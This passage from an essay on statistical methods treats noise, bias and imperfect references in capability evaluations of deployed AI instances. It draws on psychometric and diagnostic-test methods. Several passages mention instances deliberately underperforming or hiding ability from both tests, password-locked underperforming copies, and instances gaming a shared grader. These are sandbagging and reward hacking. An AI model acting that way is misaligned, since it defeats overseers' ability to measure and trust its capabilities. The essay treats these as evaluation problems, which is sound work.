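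Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, extended this approach to tests with weighted or partial credit. They use the test's reliability, r, which is the part of the variance that reflects real differences between people, to find an *effective test length*. This is the number of simple right-or-wrong items that would be equally noisy. For scores from 0 to 1 with mean μ and variance σ², it is

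n = [μ(1 − μ) − rσ²] / [σ²(1 − r)]

In the example, the mean is 0.50, the variance is 0.02 and half of the variance is noise, so n is (0.25 − 0.01) / 0.01 = 24. The capability test is about as informative as 24 independent tasks, however many subtasks and partial credits it has. The evaluator can use this length and the fitted true scores to calculate how many instances are on each side of the threshold and how many of them the test misclassifies.

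The noise in this model is also more realistic than in the normal example. On 24 tasks, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for an instance that solves half of them and about 4 for one that solves 95%. A normal model with constant noise would remove too much variation at the top of the scale.

When Livingston and Lewis checked their method, its estimate of the percentage of people correctly classified was within one percentage point of the actual value in most cases. This is less reassuring for a rare capability, because if 4% of instances are above the threshold, a test that returned a negative result for every instance would classify 96% correctly.

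### Averaging runs and counting any success

An evaluator who can test every instance several times may prefer to average the scores. Averaging k independent runs divides the within-instance variance by k. In the normal example, four runs cut the standard deviation of the noise from 10 to 5, and the share scoring above 65 falls from 14.4% to 9.0%. With sixteen runs the share is 7.3%, still above the true 6.7%. Retesting a subset and removing the noise variance gets closer to the true share with far fewer runs, but it doesn't improve the score of any single instance.

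Taking each instance's best score inflates the estimate instead. With four runs each, about 35% of instances would score above 65 at least once, which is five times the true share.

When a run can only succeed or fail, and succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. AI researchers call the average of this chance over many tasks pass@k, as in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). They can use the same n runs of a task to estimate the chance for any k up to n. The estimate is the proportion of possible sets of k runs that include at least one success. If one of five runs succeeded, for example, six of the ten possible sets of three include that run, so the estimate for three runs is 0.6. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the variance of this estimate, assuming that runs are independent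 given the true success probability.

The rule for combining runs matters a great deal for the learning fleet. The last column below uses error rates from the start of the year for the survey a year later:

| Rule | Sensitivity at the start | Specificity at the start | Apparent share at the start (truth: 4%) | Corrected share a year later (truth: 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.77 | 0.972 | 5.8% | 9.0% |
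| Any of three runs | 0.98 | 0.931 | 10.5% | 11.6% |
| At least two of three | 0.84 | 0.986 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.998 | 2.2% | 5.8% |

As before, counting any success as a pass raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because an instance just below the threshold now has a 66% chance of testing positive. Requiring two successes out of three lowers both error rates. Requiring all three misses half of the capable instances, but it gives the most accurate corrected share after the fleet has changed, because very few of the growing number of instances just below the threshold pass all three times. That accuracy is partly luck, since the rule also undercounts instances that have newly crossed the threshold.

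The table assumes that the threshold concerns a typical attempt. If one success in three tries is enough, many of the instances "just below" the threshold are above it. The number of tries can also change the apparent direction of a trend. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a model's success rates on one try and over 256 tries can move in opposite directions after further training. In *Business Arena*, nearly half of all runs avoided a loss, but only four of the 15 models did so in every run.

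### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Methods based on repetition estimate the average result an instance would get if it took the same test endlessly. That average is the right target only if the test has no error that persists across repetitions. For diet surveys, *A New Statistical Method for Estimating Usual Intakes of Nearly-Daily Consumed Foods* states the assumption that the mean of many daily recalls approximates a person's usual intake. This assumption would fail if people always forgot to report their snacks. The corresponding assumption for a capability test would fail if the test gave every instance too small a computation budget.

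Suppose the short test takes 10 points off every score. The average in the normal example falls from 50 to 40, and removing the noise gives an estimated share of 0.6% instead of the true 6.7%. The raw share from single runs would be 3.9%, which is also too low but closer, because noise raises the share above the threshold and partly offsets the bias. An evaluator who removes the noise without checking for bias can therefore get a worse estimate than the raw share. Comparing short-test scores with reference assessments for even a few dozen instances would show an average gap of 10 points.

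Reruns can also miss error that comes from the choice of tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval for its ability on problems of this kind by only 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from which problems were chosen.

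If an evaluator gave each instance its own random tasks and reran those same tasks, the benefit would be similarly small. Suppose the noise of SD 10 in the normal example divides between tasks and runs as it did for that median model. Four reruns would then lower the share above 65 only from 14.4% to 13.2%, and unlimited reruns to 12.8%. Four tests with fresh tasks each time would lower it to 9.0%. Giving every instance the same tasks avoids some of this spread, but an unusually hard set then lowers every instance's score.

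A faulty grader is worse, since fresh tasks may not help either. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of the checking programs for a set of software tasks. The audit found 28 defects, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. All but one were at first blamed on the model. The paper notes that accepting incorrect work limits what repeated attempts can achieve, because each extra attempt is another chance to produce incorrect work that passes. Comparing failed runs exposed some of the defects, since the test may be at fault when many attempts fail in exactly the same way.

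### How far the tail depends on the assumed shape

A mean and a variance don't determine how many instances lie far above the average. In the earlier example where 960 instances solve 40% of the tasks and 40 solve 90%, the mean is 42% and the standard deviation is 9.8 points. A normal distribution with those values puts 3.3% of instances above a threshold of 60%, fairly close to the true 4%. With a threshold of 80%, the true share is still 4%, but the normal distribution puts fewer than one instance in 10,000 above it.

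A plot of the scores would reveal such an obvious gap, but the job-skills tests show that other cases are harder. On one form of the test, with about 3,000 examinees, 7.3% scored in the fourth of five levels. The four-parameter beta model predicted 7.1% and a model based on individual questions predicted 7.5%, so both fitted the observed scores well at that level. But the upper limit of the beta distribution was lower than the true score needed for the fourth level, so under that model nobody belonged there and everyone who reached it had been lucky. The error rates that Lee, Hanson and Brennan report for the question-based model imply that about 3% of examinees belonged in the fourth level or above.

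The two models also gave similar estimates of the test's overall accuracy at that cut-off, 93% and 95%. An evaluator could therefore validate either model by its fit and its estimate of overall accuracy and still not know whether any instance is above a high threshold.

Skewed data cause similar problems. In the South African survey, the transformation failed for vitamin A. One reason may be organ meat, which supplied 32% of the vitamin A eaten by children aged three to five, though only 9% of them had eaten any the day before. Nel and colleagues cite other researchers who had the same problem and advise caution about the vitamin A results. Capability could be skewed in the same way if most instances have no security skills and a few have a package that greatly changes what they can do.

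An evaluator who uses these methods should fit several plausible distributions and report how much the estimated tail share varies between them. If the estimates differ widely, more test runs of the same kind are unlikely to resolve the disagreement. Reference assessments can resolve it, because they allow direct estimation and conditional calibration, which assume nothing about the shape of the distribution.

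## Estimating error rates without a certain reference

A reference assessment can also be wrong. Experts may spend several days on an instance and still fail to draw out a capability, because the instance refuses or underperforms on purpose, or because even a generous budget was too small. The error rates used in the Rogan–Gladen correction then measure how well the test agrees with the reference, not how well it detects the capability.

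Medical researchers also have to estimate error rates without a certain reference. Walter and Irwig, in a 1988 review, note that about a third of articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. They add that assuming a senior clinician is always right, though tempting, biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

### When the reference misses capable instances

Suppose a validation set has 500 instances above the threshold and 500 below it. The reference fails 20% of the capable instances and passes none of the incapable ones. Its errors are independent of the test's, so the test is equally likely to pass a capable instance whether or not the reference passed it.

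The reference puts 600 instances below the threshold: the 500 that belong there and 100 that do not. The test gives a negative result to 475 of the 500 and to 20 of the 100, or 495 in all. Its specificity therefore looks like 495/600, or 0.825, although it is really 0.95. The test correctly flagged the other 80 missed instances, but the evaluator counts them as false positives. Sensitivity still looks like 0.80, and the running example's corrected share becomes

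(0.08 + 0.825 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.825 − 1) = −15%

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the general formula. The apparent specificity is too low by

c·(1 − Se_R)·J / P(reference negative)

where c is the capable share of the validation set and Se_R is the sensitivity of the reference. Here that is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.75 / 0.6 = 0.125. The error depends heavily on c:

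| Capable share of the validation set | Apparent specificity | Corrected share (truth: 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.825 | −15.2% |
| 20% | 0.914 | −0.8% |
| 4% (random sample of the population) | 0.944 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.948 | 3.8% |

With a random sample, the correction returns the share that the reference itself would have found, which is 80% of the true share. This is tolerable, but the error is much larger when the validation set contains many capable instances, because those that the reference misses contaminate the group it labels incapable.

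A second reference assessment helps less than one might expect. Two independent assessments that each miss 20% together miss only 4%, but the corrected share in the half-capable set is still only 0.2%. Measuring specificity on a group where the capability is rare helps more. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, credit this idea to Greenberg and Jekel, who proposed in 1969 to estimate false positives where a disease is rare and false negatives where it is common.

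References can also produce false positives, for example when an instance finds a leaked answer. If the true share in a random sample is 4%, and the reference catches every capable instance but wrongly passes 2% of the others, the test's sensitivity would appear to be 0.56 and the corrected share would be 5.9%.

An evaluator who knows the reference's error rates can correct for its errors if the two examinations err independently. In the half-capable set, the reference found 400 capable instances. Its sensitivity is 0.80, which implies that 500 instances are capable. So 100 of the 600 reference negatives are capable, and the test should have flagged 80 of them. It flagged 105 of the reference negatives, which leaves 25 false positives among the 500 incapable instances, or 5%.

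But measuring the reference's error rates seems to require a better reference, whose own error rates would then need measuring. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, replies that practitioners gradually learn about a test from other evidence, such as autopsies. For adapted instances, the nearest equivalent to an autopsy might be a case where the reference assessment rates an instance incapable and the instance later breaks into a real network. Such cases would prove that the reference misses some capable instances, but there would probably be too few to show how many.

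### When the test and the reference miss the same instances

Two tests are unlikely to make independent errors if something about the instance causes the miss. An instance that refuses intrusion tasks or hides its ability may do so in both tests.

Suppose the reference misses exactly the 100 capable instances that the test also misses. Every capable instance that the reference finds then tests positive, so sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is 80%. Of the 600 reference negatives, 575 also test negative (475 correctly, plus the 100 shared misses), so specificity appears to be 0.958.

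With these rates, the corrected share in the running example is 4.0%. This is correct only because the overstated sensitivity lowers the estimate, the overstated specificity raises it, and the two effects happen to cancel at a true share of 4%. A true share of 1% would come out as 1.7%, and one of 10% as 8.7%. The apparent sensitivity does not show how many capable instances both examinations miss. It would still be 100% if 80% of capable instances hid their ability from both.

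Obradović studied a real case of this kind, the BinaxNOW rapid test for COVID-19. The reference was a laboratory PCR test, which almost always detects the virus's genetic material if the sample contains it. But if the swab picked up no virus, PCR misses the infection, and a rapid test on a swab from the same place probably will too. The rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR detected. If PCR itself misses 10% of infections and gives no false positives, the rapid test actually misses between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

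An evaluator might try to save effort by re-examining only the instances on which the test and the reference disagree, which epidemiologists call discrepant analysis. Subtil and colleagues report that this method is mostly rejected in the literature because it usually makes a test look better than it is, but they found it preferable to the alternatives in some settings. In the half-capable set with independent errors, a perfect re-examination of the 185 disputed instances would give a sensitivity of 0.83, a specificity of 0.95 and a corrected share of 4.1%. With shared misses, re-examination would change nothing, because the test and the reference agree on every instance they both miss.

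### Instances whose status is known

Another approach is to build the validation set from instances whose status the evaluator already knows. A copy trained until it reliably solves intrusion tasks is certainly capable. The evaluator could also train some copies to underperform unless a prompt contains a password, then check how many the reference assessment exposes.

It is harder to confirm that instances are incapable. The natural candidates for this comparison group are copies without the relevant adaptation, such as fresh copies of a base model that many teams have failed to raise above the threshold. If 1% of the supposedly incapable group is capable after all, the measured false-positive rate rises from 5% to 5.75%, and the corrected share falls from 4% to 3.0%. In effect, the correction measures how far the capable share of the population exceeds that of the comparison group.

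Known instances may also be easier to classify than real ones, partly because they run in the evaluator's own harness with clean memories. Another reason is that training usually puts a copy well above the threshold, and a copy without the adaptation may be well below it, so the instances close to the threshold, which are the hardest to classify, would be missing. In the earlier example of a learning fleet, an evaluator who measured error rates only on clearly capable and clearly incapable copies would use 0.99 for both sensitivity and specificity. The corrected share would be 4.9% at the start of the year, when the true share is 4%, and 8.7% a year later, when the true share is 6%.

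The same problem occurs in laboratory medicine. Obradović notes that PCR tests for COVID-19 performed exceptionally well on samples researchers had prepared themselves but still missed infections in patients, for the reason above. Speybroeck and colleagues list other differences between the laboratory and the field, including organisms that trigger a false reaction and the technicians' experience.

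### Two tests and two populations

Hui and Walter found a way to estimate error rates without knowing any individual's true status. Their method, a *latent-class model*, treats the true status as a hidden variable and estimates the values that best explain the observed results.

If an evaluator gives two tests to every instance in one population, there are four possible outcomes: both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, and both negative. The four proportions add up to one, so only three are free to vary. But there are five unknowns: the true share and each test's sensitivity and specificity, so infinitely many combinations of these values would fit the data equally well.

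A second population with a different true share adds three more free proportions but only one more unknown, if the tests' error rates are the same in both. That makes six of each, and the equations can be solved. For a population with true share π, the proportion positive on both tests is

π·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

and the other outcomes have similar formulas. Roughly speaking, the method works because disagreements between the tests have different causes in the two populations. Where the capability is rare, most of them come from false positives. Where it is common, most come from misses.

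Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test:

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Mantoux only | 4 | 31 |
| Tine only | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. The estimated false-positive rates were 0.7% for Mantoux and 1.6% for Tine, and the estimated miss rates were 3.4% and 3.1%. The tests had missed similar shares, 3.0% and 3.3%, of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. The culture results could not be used to check the false-positive rates this way. Greenberg and Jekel's simpler approach, which treated Mantoux as error-free, gave similar estimates for Tine of 1.7% false positives and 3.4% misses.

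### Whether capability tests meet the assumptions

The method assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the true status (*conditional independence*), that the error rates are the same in both populations, and that the true shares differ between them. The table shows what happens when one of the first two assumptions fails. Both tests have a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a true specificity of 0.95, except where stated, and the true shares are 4% and 30%.

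| What is different | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | Estimated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0% and 30.0% |
| Half of each test's false positives are also false positives on the other | 0.80 | 0.98 | 7.7% and 32.7% |
| Half of each test's misses are also misses on the other | 0.88 | 0.95 | 3.6% and 27.1% |
| Specificity is 0.90 in the second population | 0.70 | 0.955 | 5.3% and 40.6% |

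These figures ignore sampling error, so a larger survey would not improve them. The fit would not reveal the problem either, because the model has six unknowns and six free proportions and therefore reproduces the data exactly in every row. For a rare capability, shared false positives are the most harmful, because under the model, agreement between the tests is evidence that they are right.

Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example, the Mantoux and Tine tests, may not qualify. Vacek argued in 1985 that the two might make the same mistakes, since both depend on the body's reaction to tuberculin, a protein extract from the tuberculosis bacterium. Two capability tests that share a grader can also make the same mistakes, because an instance that has learned to satisfy the grader without doing the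 work will pass both. If the tests share tools, both will miss a capable instance that depends on customer software neither test provides. If they share a prompt, both will miss a capable instance that refuses or misreads it.

An intrusion test and an examination of the instance's skills, training data and work logs would have less in common. But even tests with nothing in common can make dependent errors, because an instance just below the threshold is more likely to pass both by luck than one far below it. In the learning fleet at the start of the year, two separate tests would both wrongly flag about 0.57% of incapable instances, compared with 0.08% if their errors were independent. The Hui–Walter method would then estimate a share of 4.7% instead of 4%, given a second population with a larger true share but the same mix of instances on each side of the threshold.

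The other two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. If the true shares are equal, the method has no unique solution, and if they are close, small sampling errors have large effects. Hui and Walter's groups had estimated shares of 2.7% and 71.7%. For a rare capability, the evaluator would have to look for a group with a much higher share, perhaps among customers who do security work. But the tests' error rates are probably different in such a group too. Adding laboratory-trained copies to one population would increase the difference in shares but create the same problem.

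### Allowing for dependent errors

Vacek's way to represent dependence was to add a covariance to the model. If c₁ is the covariance of the two test results among capable instances, the probability that one of them passes both tests is

Se₁·Se₂ + c₁

and a second covariance, c₀, does the same job for the incapable instances. With two tests in one population, there are now seven unknowns and still only three free proportions. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, note that standard methods need at least four different tests to estimate everything.

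With fewer tests, the estimates need outside information. Dendukuri and Joseph used Bayesian priors based on earlier studies and clinical opinion to estimate how many of 162 Cambodian refugees to Canada had an intestinal worm, *Strongyloides*. A stool examination was positive for 25% of them and a blood test for 77%. Assuming that the two tests' errors were independent, they estimated a prevalence of 76% (interval 52% to 91%). Allowing for positive covariances between the tests raised the estimate to 85% (interval 54% to 99%), and setting those covariances to their largest possible values raised it to 91%.

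Dendukuri and Joseph stress that in a model like this the prior still has an influence even with an infinite sample, so collecting more data would not have settled the matter. An evaluator with two similar capability tests would be in the same position, with less past experience to draw on.

Researchers disagree about how much dependence matters in practice. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) finds that ignoring it usually causes little bias, even when a shared cause has a moderate effect on both tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 people with five tests each and found that ignoring dependence biased the estimated error rates and produced intervals that too often missed the true values. Allowing for dependence reduced precision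 only slightly in their simulations, so they recommend it even when researchers are unsure that dependence exists. This is good advice with five tests, but with two the extra terms make the result depend on the prior.

It may also be impossible to tell from the data which form of dependence is right. Subtil and colleagues cite work showing that models with different dependence structures can fit equally well but give different error rates. It is safest to choose the structure based on how the tests work. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, allows for dependence between two antibody tests because they measure the same biological process, but treats them as independent of tests that detect the bacterium itself.

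### Several raters and no answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a related method for several observers who classify the same cases. Applied to capability tests, it works as follows:

1. Guess each instance's status, for example by majority vote among the tests.
2. Estimate the true share and each test's error rates as if the guesses were right.
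3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each instance is capable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the results stop changing.

AI researchers now use the method to combine labels from language models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to two models that sorted code comments by type of task and type of AI contribution. With only two raters, the counts alone cannot determine the error rates. The study therefore used 400 human labels to set the starting values and a prior that favoured accurate raters. It also assumed that the two models erred independently.

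That assumption is doubtful for language models. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that they overlap in training data, architecture and prompt templates, and so fail in the same ways. This can greatly affect an individual verdict. In the running example's population, an instance that tests positive on two tests has a 91% chance of being capable if the tests are independent, but only a 52% chance if half of each test's false positives are shared.

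Agreement among raters cannot reveal errors they share. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement, is zero whenever a panel is unanimous, even if the panel is wrong. Newer methods try to model shared errors. One of them, CARE, estimates judges' biases and correlations without labels, according to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026). But such a method still has to assume something about how the errors are related, and an evaluator with two or three capability tests has few ways to check that assumption.

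### Reporting a range of true shares

If none of these methods gives trustworthy error rates, an evaluator may still be able to justify limits on them. The honest result is then the range of true shares compatible with the data and those limits. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, notes that the ordinary correction formula is enough to find this range. The corrected share rises with the assumed specificity and falls with the assumed sensitivity, so the lower end comes from the lowest specificity and highest sensitivity, and the upper end from the highest specificity and lowest sensitivity.

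Suppose the evaluator in the running example is confident only that sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.90 and specificity between 0.93 and 0.97. The lower limit for specificity might come from deployed instances and a reference thought to miss some capable ones independently of the test, and the upper limit from laboratory copies that are easy to classify. With 8% of instances testing positive, the corrected shares are:

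| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.93 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| 0.80 | 1.4% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.90 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.7% |

The evaluator would report a true share between 1.2% and 7.5%. Unlike a Bayesian prior, the limits do not weight some values in the range above others, so the midpoint is not a best estimate. If the evaluator could not rule out a specificity of 0.92, the range would include zero.

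This range does not yet include the uncertainty in the apparent share. Applying the formula to both ends of the share's 95% interval (6.3% to 9.7%), each time with the error rates that widen the range most, gives a range of 0 to 10%.

Such a range can still be informative if the share is large compared with the plausible false-positive rate. In *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, Toulis (2020) treated the error rates of antibody tests as unknown and found that surveys in California were compatible with a prevalence from 0% to 2%. For New York state, where more people had been infected, the range was 13% to 17%.

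The range narrows if the evaluator knows how sensitivity and specificity are related. In the half-capable validation set, the evaluator might know that the reference misses 20% of capable instances and has no false positives, but not whether the test misses the same ones. By Obradović's method, sensitivity could then be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84 and specificity from 0.79 to 0.99. But the two must rise together, because each capable instance that the reference missed and the test flagged adds a correct detection and removes a false positive. If 8% test positive, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 8.4%. Combining the lowest sensitivity with the highest specificity would wrongly extend the range to 11%.

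Evaluators should put the limits on the error rates, not on the share of negative results that are correct. Stoye criticises an earlier analysis of COVID-19 that assumed 60% to 90% of negative results were correct. With that assumption, the estimated prevalence among the people tested could never be zero, even if every test came back negative. Likewise, an evaluator who assumes that 1% to 5% of the instances that test negative are capable has already assumed a true share of roughly 1% or more.

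Customers' refusals to allow testing can widen the range more than test error does. If 10% of customers refuse and nothing is known about their instances, anywhere from none to all of those instances could be above the threshold. If each customer has the same number of instances, the range of 1.2% to 7.5% among tested instances becomes 1.1% to 16.7% for the whole population.
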